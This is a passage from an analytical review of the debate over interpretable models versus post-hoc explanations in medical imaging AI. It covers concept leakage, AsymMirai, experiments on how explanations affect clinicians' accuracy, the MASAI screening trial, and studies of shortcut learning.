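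I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the diagnosis. The quantity I, mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks when the model's version of it reveals more about the diagnosis than the true concept would.

A model can also predict a concept accurately from the wrong evidence. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used heatmaps to show that accurate concept predictions may rely on features unrelated to the concept. Heatmaps are a post-hoc method, so their use in finding this fault in an interpretable model is a little awkward for Rudin's position.

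Another way to detect leakage is to replace the model's predicted concepts with the true ones. A sound model should become more accurate, because its final stage then has better information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tried this on everyday photographs. Three designs improved, but a fourth became much less accurate because its final stage had relied on information about the answer encoded in the exact concept scores.

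Leakage complicates any comparison between concept models and black boxes. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) notes that leakage inflates accuracy and makes a user's corrections less reliable. If a concept model matches a black box's accuracy, part of that accuracy may come from information the bottleneck was meant to keep out.

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks some leakage is necessary. A list of named findings rarely includes everything in an image that matters, and a model limited to an incomplete list will lose accuracy. In tests on bird photographs, models that restricted leakage lost the most accuracy when they had fewer concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept leakage as long as the model still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training models to be accurate when a user supplies all the true concepts.

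This could suit a hospital that mainly wants to correct a model's mistakes. But it gives up the property Rudin valued, because the listed findings are no longer the whole basis of the output. Like a good post-hoc explanation, they show only part of that basis.

### Mirai and AsymMirai

Mirai is a network that uses a screening mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next one to five years. Its concordance (the share of patient pairs it ranks in the right order) varies between populations. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports values of 0.76 to 0.81 in tests from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, but *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports only 0.63 in Mexican women.

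Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) built *AsymMirai*, a simpler model than Mirai that predicts risk using only differences between the left and right breasts. The idea came from an experiment in which the team, which again included Rudin, mirrored the images so that both breasts looked the same. Mirai then consistently predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's early layers, which extract features from each image, but replaces the later ones with a subtraction between the two breasts' features at each location. It then finds the window with the largest difference in each of two views and averages the two differences to get a risk score.

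Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on the same screening examinations:

| Years ahead | Patients | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 10,523 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 6,807 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The paper describes AsymMirai's performance as similar to Mirai's and notes that the confidence intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of equality when both models score the same patients, and the paper's direct comparison found a statistically significant difference at every horizon. At five years, AsymMirai's AUC is 0.16 above chance and Mirai's is 0.21 above, so the simpler model loses about a quarter of Mirai's advantage. The one-year AUC fell more for African American women (from 0.82 with Mirai to 0.73 with AsymMirai) than for White women (from 0.89 to 0.84).

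As an explanation of Mirai, AsymMirai has the weakness that Rudin describes. Their scores correlate at about 0.7, so AsymMirai accounts for only about half of the variation in Mirai's scores. Donnelly and colleagues accept that Mirai uses more than asymmetry and that they cannot explain its prediction when the two models disagree. These limits do not count against AsymMirai as a replacement, because a replacement does not have to match Mirai.

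AsymMirai draws a red box around the difference it used, which can help a radiologist spot a mistake. It gave one 60-year-old woman a moderate risk because one image left out her breast implant. A radiologist could see the problem and disregard the score. Mirai, however, had correctly placed her at low risk, so in her case the box only made AsymMirai's own error easier to find. But Mirai gave high scores to two other women who remained free of cancer, with nothing to show why. Like a heatmap, the box shows where to look but not which feature of the tissue produced the difference.

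### The accuracy cost in 2026

Whether interpretability still reduces accuracy depends partly on how much of the calculation a model has to expose. *Certified, Not Explained* says that concept bottlenecks lose some accuracy but produce findings that a user can correct. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that models that obtain their concepts automatically, without human labels, still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks.

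Other researchers report no loss of accuracy. Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE*, describe a model that combines scans with other patient data. For each patient, it selects a limited number of input elements, such as image patches, and makes its diagnosis from those alone. They report an accuracy gain of 9.1 percentage points on iCTCF, a COVID-19 dataset, and argue that their method has no built-in conflict between accuracy and explainability.

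SMILE exposes less than AsymMirai, however. It shows which patches reached the classifier, but the classifier is still a neural network, so a doctor cannot see how it used them. The choice of patches could also leak the diagnosis. The part that chooses them processes the whole scan first, so in principle it could select the top corner for sick patients and the bottom corner for healthy ones, and the classifier could predict the diagnosis from the position.

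These results suggest that an interpretable design reduces performance little or not at all when it leaves most of the network unconstrained, and more when it substantially restricts what the network can use. The evidence is limited. A fair comparison would use the same early layers and training data for both models, test them on thousands of patients from other hospitals, and check the interpretable model for leakage. IAIA-BL meets the first condition but was tested on only 78 images. AsymMirai was tested on enough patients, and it performed worse than the black-box model.

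Even a clear gap in test accuracy can be hard to interpret. Barnett and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 may have inferred a patient's age from the density of her breast tissue, which would help it predict cancer but give no information about the mass. If a black box is more accurate because it relies on a scanner marker, that advantage may disappear at another hospital.

Sometimes the black box really will perform better. *Stop comparing spells* describes a hypothetical readable model that detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one that detects 85%. Among 1,000 such patients, the readable model would give 100 fewer warnings. The article argues that such gaps often reflect too little investment in interpretable methods. That may well be true, but a hospital that needs a model this year must choose from existing ones, and Rudin's own mandate would let it use the opaque one if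 it performs better.

For language models, developers may no longer have a choice between a black box and an interpretable model. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, observes that Rudin wrote when developers still had that choice, whereas nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts specify in advance, for the reasoning, and using the language model only to translate text into those variables and the result back into prose. Translating text into the variables remains an unsolved problem. A hospital that wants a tool only for reading mammograms still has the choice Rudin described, and it can test an interpretable model and a black box side by side on its own patients.

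## The case for approximate explanations and the evidence from clinicians

A hospital may test an interpretable model and a black box on its own patients, find that the black box is more accurate, and buy it. It then has to decide whether to show doctors an explanation with each output, even though the explanation only approximates the network. Hatherley and colleagues think such explanations are worth having. Some of their reasons are philosophical, but they also claim that explanations help clinicians make better decisions. Researchers can test that claim by giving clinicians the same model with and without explanations.

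### What an approximation can do for a doctor

Hatherley and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations do not replicate a network's reasoning, but they deny that a doctor needs a replica. They say she does need what they call functional understanding, roughly the ability to anticipate what the model will do. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations made users better at predicting how a model's outputs would change when its inputs changed. They argue that a doctor who can do this has some causal understanding of the model and can decide how much weight to give it.

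An explanation can be wrong and still provide this. Suppose a doctor reads that a portable scan adds about 0.5 to the invented pneumonia model's score, when the true figure is 0.6. She would still correctly expect the man's flag to disappear if staff scanned him in the radiology department, and she would know to be wary of flags on portable scans.

Hatherley and colleagues also object to treating the black box problem as a single problem with a single solution. Following the philosopher Maya Krishnan, they separate three questions: whether a doctor is justified in accepting a model's output, whether she can detect bias in the model, and how she should resolve a disagreement with it. An explanation that fails to reveal bias might still help her settle a disagreement.

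Their claim about justification is the hardest to assess, because a convincing explanation supports a doctor's decision only if it would probably have been less convincing had the model been wrong. Suppose 80% of a network's flags are correct, and the explanation looks convincing for 90% of the correct flags and 60% of the wrong ones. Once the doctor has seen a convincing explanation, the probability that the flag is correct is

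0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.86

If the explanation looks convincing for 90% of the wrong flags as well, the probability stays at 0.80 and she has learned nothing. This calculation does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful, which favours Hatherley and colleagues' position. An unfaithful explanation could be useful evidence if it looks convincing less often when the model is wrong.

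### Idealised models and their known errors

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong would matter little if false descriptions could still provide understanding. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that science relies on models and idealisations that are literally false. He writes that the tools that make a black box understandable "need not be truthful representations of the models". The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats gas molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it predicts the pressure in a car tyre well.

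But an engineer who uses the ideal gas law knows which of its assumptions are false and when they start to matter. At very high pressure, or when a gas is close to liquefying, she uses a different equation. A doctor looking at a heatmap usually has no such guidance. Grad-CAM, for instance, leaves out the evidence against a diagnosis, and the image doesn't show that anything is missing. A LIME surrogate may fit the network well for one patient and badly for the next, but both explanations look the same on the screen.

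This reply is a stronger objection to how hospitals now use explanations than to Páez's general point. Developers could measure where an explanation method fails and give doctors the results, much as a textbook gives the limits of the gas law. Hatherley and colleagues already recommend telling clinicians about a diagnostic system's strengths, weaknesses and known difficult cases. Giving them the same information about the explanation method would make the comparison with idealised models much stronger.

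### Doctors' own stated reasons

Defenders of approximate explanations also rely on a comparison with human experts, whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. A radiologist may recognise a cancer at a glance and only then mention the spikes around its edge. Hatherley and colleagues add that human explanations are often biased and encourage overconfidence, and they see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

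The comparison shows that a stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the judgement. If the radiologist mentions spikes, a colleague can look for them, and their presence is evidence of cancer whatever first caught the radiologist's attention. A heatmap is less useful in this respect because it marks a place without identifying what is there.

Hatherley and colleagues also note in a footnote that justifications that played no part in a judgement "cannot be reliably action guiding". For example, a manager might refuse to pay for new equipment and cite a genuine lack of money, when his real worry is that the change would weaken his own position. Lack of money is a good justification for refusing, but he would still refuse if the money arrived, so his stated reason is no guide to what he will do.

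The pneumonia model has the same fault if its explanation mentions only the opacity. A doctor would expect the flag to disappear once the opacity cleared, but the model would still give a follow-up portable scan a score of 0.6. Doctors whose stated reasons were this unreliable would also mislead their colleagues, but those colleagues can question them, ask for a second reading and learn whose judgement to doubt, which gives hospitals some protection. The comparison with human reasons is therefore a good reason to put the model's explanations through similar checks, but it does not show that they would pass.

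### Heatmaps and lung lesions

Hatherley and colleagues rely most on an experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In it, 113 American radiologists, with an average of 13.5 years' experience, judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed at least one lung lesion, and seven of the X-rays did. Every radiologist saw the model's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

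The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a radiologist's accuracy on lesion images and her accuracy on clear images. It was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

All of this gain came from the clear images. Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the reported averages imply that the share of clear images judged correctly rose from about 68% to about 77% with heatmaps. Each radiologist with heatmaps raised about four fewer false alarms, which is a benefit because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan.

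The heatmaps also did not help radiologists catch the model's mistakes. Radiologists who saw only the score overruled 57.7% of its wrong predictions, while those with heatmaps overruled 50.8%. Hatherley and colleagues quote the paper's statement that experts with explanations were "more likely to overrule them when they were wrong". That is true of the paper's other experiment, in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected circuit boards, but the opposite was true of the radiologists. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, read the medical result as a possible sign of over-reliance, or accepting a model's output without checking it enough. The evidence is thin, however, because the reported accuracy figures imply that the model was wrong about only five of the 50 images.

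Greater deference to the model could explain most of the improvement. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and an explanation makes readers agree with it more often by an amount δ, whether it is right or wrong. They gain pδ correct answers and lose (1 − p)δ, so their accuracy changes by

pδ − (1 − p)δ = (2p − 1)δ

This is positive for any model that is right more than half the time. In the radiology experiment p was 0.9, and radiologists with heatmaps agreed with correct predictions 9.7 points more often. If they had also agreed with wrong predictions 9.7 points more often, their ordinary accuracy would have risen by 0.8 × 9.7, or 7.8 points. It actually rose by about 8 points.

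Deferring to a good model is sensible, and the heatmaps may well have led radiologists to do so. But Senoner and colleagues did not tell the radiologists how accurate the model was. Telling them it was right nine times out of ten might have produced the same gain without heatmaps, and the experiment had no group to test this.

### Models that are wrong

Five scattered errors are a weak test of whether explanations expose a bad model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised experiment, published in 2023, that was designed to test this. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung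 disease was the cause.

Each clinician saw some cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations.

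The explanations therefore restored about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were with no AI.

This result is discouraging because the fault was visible. The University of Michigan reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. If any heatmap could warn a clinician about a shortcut, these should have. The clinicians, who were not radiologists, may not have realised that the highlighted areas were irrelevant, or they may have looked at the heatmaps mainly for confirmation. A faithful explanation protects a patient only if the reader recognises the problem and acts on it.

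Another experiment, run in 2022, compared two formats of explanation. 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional AI system that was wrong about two of them. The explanations were either boxes drawn around the relevant part of the image or a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, somewhat like the prototypes in some interpretable models. Radiologists on the research team prepared both kinds by hand.

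The boxes made physicians more accurate when the advice was right but not when it was wrong, and physicians who saw them accepted the advice faster in both cases. They did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the effect. There was no network for the boxes to explain, which supports the view that an explanation can help without replicating a model. It also means that an improvement in physicians' accuracy is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

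The table below shows the percentage of correct decisions in these experiments. In the Michigan row, "right" and "wrong" stand for the standard and biased models.

| Experiment | Comparison | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory workers | Score alone → heatmap added | 93.5 → 98.6 | 86.4 → 96.9 |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | Score alone → heatmap added | 72.4 → 82.1 | 57.7 → 50.8 |
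| University of Michigan, hospital clinicians | Prediction alone → explanation added | 75.9 → 77.4 | 61.7 → 63.9 |
| Experiment with 220 physicians | Example image → box | 85.3 → 92.8 | 26.1 → 23.6 |

Only the factory workers clearly improved at both tasks. When the advice was wrong, the physicians read about one in four X-rays correctly. This is alarming, but nobody read these X-rays without advice, so the experiment cannot show how many of the mistakes the advice caused.

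### Explanations in words

Language models can now explain a diagnosis in fluent sentences, and many doctors prefer these to heatmaps. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of explanation on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images: 20 with only the AI's suggested finding, 20 with the finding and a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with the finding and a written explanation, and 20 with all three. Kayser and colleagues chose the cases so that the suggested finding was right 70% of the time.

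The explanations came from a text generator that was trained on radiology reports and given the suggested finding in advance. When the suggestion was wrong, it generated a justification for the wrong answer in a radiologist's style. Across all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, though, readers given only text were 6.2 points less accurate than readers given heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than readers given both.

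Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. These ratings did not measure faithfulness or whether the AI's suggestion was right. An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong disease. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave explanations that the radiologists rated highly. Participants were more inclined to agree with the suggestion when they saw these explanations than when they saw none.

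The effect of explanations depended heavily on these ratings. When a right suggestion came with a medically sound explanation, or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one, text and heatmap together made readers 6.3 points more accurate than no explanation did. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the suggestion, heatmaps made readers 4.9 points less accurate. If the AI was wrong but its text was fairly sound, readers were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than with no explanation.

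Kayser and colleagues' result fits the probability calculation above, since an explanation is informative when it looks worse for wrong outputs. It also resembles the text system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which highlighted sensible words only when its answer was right. This implies that if developers improve the medical quality of the explanations without improving the model, doctors could become worse at noticing its errors.

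A larger experiment suggests that experience offers some protection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of skin diagnosis that Orson Xu and colleagues published in August 2026, with nearly 800 participants ranging from lay people to primary care physicians. Some participants saw only a prediction, while others saw an explanation written by a language model (DHInsights, 2026). Among lay people, the written explanations produced the largest improvement when the AI was right, about 13%, and the largest decline when it was wrong, about 21%.

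The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced readers treat it as part of the evidence. That would also help explain the over-reliance in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, whose participants included students and no specialist radiologists. The physicians did defer more, however, when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, particularly when a written explanation came with it.

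### Trust

In many studies, clinicians report whether explanations make them trust a model, which is easier to measure than whether explanations improve their decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies in medical imaging. Four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. More trust is an improvement only if clinicians previously trusted the model too little.

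An explanation can raise trust for reasons that have little to do with its content. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that gave no insight into a recommendation produced about as much reported trust as real ones. In the skin cancer study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues compared the features that clinicians and the AI gave as reasons for a diagnosis, using only images on which both had reached the same diagnosis. If clinicians were checking the AI's reasons, they should have trusted it more when those reasons matched their own. The explanations did increase trust, but the correlation between trust and the overlap in reasons was 0.087, which is statistically detectable but very weak.

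Preferences are no better a guide to usefulness. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' experiment ranked the system with written explanations highest on average, but it led them to accept more wrong suggestions than any other system did. They ranked the heatmap system lowest, below even the system with no explanation, and thought it was on average 17% less accurate than the text system, although Kayser and colleagues had made all four equally accurate.

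Drawing on user interviews, *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports a similar pattern in cancer staging, where doctors classify how far a tumour has spread. Users most trusted the explanations that most resembled clinical reasoning. A more abstract display often confused them and reduced their trust. But their trust also fell when the display exposed errors in the AI's overall decision-making, and hospitals should want trust to fall in that case.

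Which explanations people prefer also depends on who they are and what they want to do. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same heart failure prediction. Most preferred SHAP for its clear graphics, while some valued counterfactuals because they suggested possible actions. Haas and colleagues caution against reading treatment steps directly from a counterfactual. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but that the patient group was much more satisfied with counterfactuals. These findings are useful for designing a screen, but they do not show which screen leads to better diagnoses.

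### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from crediting explanations with gains that are due to the AI's predictions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that 76 of 87 comparisons between people working alone and people working with AI had positive results, while explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects. In the Michigan experiment, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, 75.9% with the standard model and 77.4% when its explanations were added. Of the total gain of 4.4 points, 2.9 came with the predictions alone and only 1.5 with the explanations.

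The proportion of wrong outputs in the test also makes a large difference to the results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so any explanation that made people more compliant would have appeared to help. Under the deference formula, if an explanation raises agreement by ten points for correct and incorrect outputs alike, accuracy rises by eight points when the model is right 90% of the time, by four when it is right 70% of the time, and not at all when it is right 50% of the time. This may partly explain why Senoner and colleagues found a clear benefit with a model that was correct on 90% of the images, while Kayser and colleagues found no overall difference at 70%.

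Senoner and colleagues explain the small benefit in the Michigan experiment differently. The same clinicians also saw biased models, which could have lowered their trust in the good one. If so, the gain in the lung lesion experiment was larger partly because the radiologists had not seen an obviously bad model. Clinicians who use a system for years will probably see it fail, and none of these experiments lasted that long.

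Even without these differences, the factory workers would stand out because they became better at rejecting wrong predictions, probably because they could check what the heatmap showed them. Their heatmaps marked places where a circuit board differed from a faultless one, so a worker could look at the marked spot and see a missing component, or see that the software had reacted to a speck of dust. A lung lesion can be small and faint, so a radiologist who looks at the marked spot may still be unsure, and the colour itself may make her more likely to agree. To make a similar check, the clinicians in the Michigan experiment would have needed to know which parts of the X-ray had no bearing on the diagnosis.

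Explanations that make a claim a doctor can check might therefore do better than heatmaps. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found some support for this in their review of 51 studies of clinicians. Explanations based on examples or named concepts improved both opinions and decisions in several studies, while attributions more often improved opinions, and their effects on decisions were less clear. But the evidence is weak. Ud Din and colleagues call such research "methodologically fragile", and the experiment with 220 physicians found that example images worked less well than boxes when the advice was correct.

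Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can cause over-reliance and suggest ways to reduce it, such as a thirty-second delay or requiring doctors to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The skin diagnosis experiment supports the second idea, since both physicians and lay people deferred more when the AI's answer came first. Letting doctors look at the scan first may not be enough. The 220 physicians opened each X-ray before the advice appeared but did not have to record a diagnosis, and most still gave a wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. A hospital could require a recorded diagnosis first, but this would take time. Kayser and colleagues found that explanations already slowed readers down, from 36 seconds per image with no explanation to 43 with text and a heatmap.

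## The case for testing the model instead of explaining it

The experiments on clinicians tested AI by measuring how it changed their diagnoses, which did not require knowing how the network worked. Some philosophers, doctors and lawyers think hospitals should judge diagnostic models the same way. In their view, good trial results justify using a model, and an explanation of its outputs is neither necessary nor a substitute for those results.

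### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on the question and describes London as the figurehead of one side. It finds neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

London argues that doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Theories about mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. London concludes that careful testing deserves more weight than a convincing account of why something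 ought to work. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients will go undiagnosed.

That charge applies only where the simpler model is less accurate, which Rudin says is less common than people assume. The mastectomy example is also about theories of disease, whereas a post-hoc explanation is about a model. But the risk is similar, since a doctor who finds a heatmap convincing may stop asking how often the model is right.

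Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen object that results from a drug trial carry over to other hospitals better than results from a model trial, because a pill is the same everywhere while a model's input depends on local equipment and staff. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development, then could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that the remedy for such failures is openness about how developers built and tested a model, not an explanation of each output. They seem right about the Thai hospital, since a heatmap would not have improved the lighting. Still, the case shows that a model needs testing in more places than a drug does. London accepts much of this. He would restrict each model to tasks on which researchers have confirmed its accuracy,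 compare it with standard care in trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

### Reliability as a reason for belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor is entitled to believe an opaque model's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, a view called computational reliabilism. They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable, none of which requires anyone to follow the model's calculations: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result depends on some quirk of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

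They also argue that explanations cannot solve the problem of opacity. Suppose a program P produces a heatmap or decision tree to explain a black box A. The user believes this attractive display represents A, but P may have left out variables that matter. To justify her belief, she needs a reason to trust P, which is the same problem she had with A.

This is a good reason not to take a heatmap on trust, but it doesn't rule out explanations. Researchers can test P much as they test A, by using it to predict how the network will respond to altered inputs and then checking the predictions. If a good record can justify belief in an opaque model, it should also be able to justify belief in an explanation method. Durán and Jongsma leave some room for this, because they eventually add transparency to their list of evidence for reliability.

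A good record at one hospital may also not carry over to another. They note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

### Ersatz understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues went further in 2021 and argued that explanations can do harm. A post-hoc rationale can give a doctor the false impression that she understands the model better, which they call "ersatz understanding". They add that explanations may obscure the source of a mistake in later investigations, particularly if a system has several opaque components that each need their own partial explanation.

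They advise regulators to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to require well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI devices by a route that usually required no trial, only evidence that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If regulators demanded explanations instead, developers might have to avoid complex models that are hard to approximate, which could reduce accuracy in image recognition.

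Babic, Gerke and colleagues do see uses for explanations outside the clinic, such as suggesting hypotheses for developers to test. They would also let users change a patient's data and see how the output changes. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although they present it as an alternative to explainability. It partly avoids ersatz understanding because the user sees the model's own output for the altered data, not a second model's approximation of it.

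In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion about decisions for individual patients. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust among staff, show how a model reaches its decisions or reduce bias, as people hope they will. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct route to the same goals, and warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use. They object to current methods, so a better method could in principle meet their objection.

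### What the MASAI trial found

The Swedish MASAI trial, an example of this kind of evidence, randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

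Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
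| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if the interval ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which it did. Lund University describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, but the interval also allows for an increase of up to 18%. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

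The figures also allow a rough check on what the extra sensitivity means. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so the counts at screening must have been about

with AI: 82 × 0.805 / 0.195 ≈ 338

without AI: 93 × 0.738 / 0.262 ≈ 262

Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have been found during follow-up without AI. Finding them early may have saved some women from a more serious cancer later, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Longer follow-up could help show how often each of these happened, but an explanation of the network's output could not.

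A health service doesn't need to know why the software gave any woman a high score to learn from these results that this way of using AI found more cancers, with much less work and no increase in false alarms. The results don't show how well the software would do without radiologists. They also don't show whether the benefit came from the marks or the risk scores, because the trial tested them together. The results may not be the same in another country. England has begun a larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) at 30 sites (The Citizen, report of the same title, 2026).

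### Shortcuts that pass a test

The main objection to relying on tests is that a model can pass them by using a shortcut. Zech and colleagues showed how large this effect can be with a pneumonia network trained on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so a model could do well just by recognising the hospital.

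In this data, a model can reach an AUC of about 0.86 by recognising the hospital, without using any information about the lungs. Across the two systems, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If a model gives every Mount Sinai image one score and every NIH image a lower one, its AUC is the average of these two shares. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind on their test images. They also trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it misclassified only 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

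The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospital systems combined, but 0.815 on patients from a third system, in Indiana. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the first two systems was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on patients from the first two systems. When one system's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network did better on patients from those two systems, but not in Indiana.

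Other researchers have found similar problems. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays were much less accurate on patients from outside the source hospitals. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip fracture network that relied on the type of scanner. In 2024 Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer. A knee joint presumably shows no sign of beer drinking, so the network must have used clues to something else, such as who the patients were or where they had their X-rays.

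### Planted shortcuts and explanations

There would be a strong case for using explanations in the clinic if they exposed shortcuts that testing missed. Whether they do is hard to check with real models, because nobody knows for certain what those models rely on. Adebayo and colleagues therefore planted the shortcuts themselves. They used hand X-rays, which a network had to sort by bone age, as well as knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one version they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. In others they added a striped pattern or blurred the background.

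They then checked that each network had learned the shortcut. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network had put in some other class, added the signal, and counted how many moved to the class the signal went with. If more than 85% moved, they considered the network to rely on the shortcut. In clean networks, used for comparison, fewer than 10% moved for each of the three signals.

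Four heatmap methods gave mixed results on the hand X-rays. The researchers scored the similarity of two heatmaps on a scale where 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. When a network relied on the tag, its heatmaps for tagged images scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, so an engineer who suspected the tag could have confirmed the suspicion. But heatmaps for the clean network, which ignored the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal on tagged images. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore fairly weak evidence that the network uses it.

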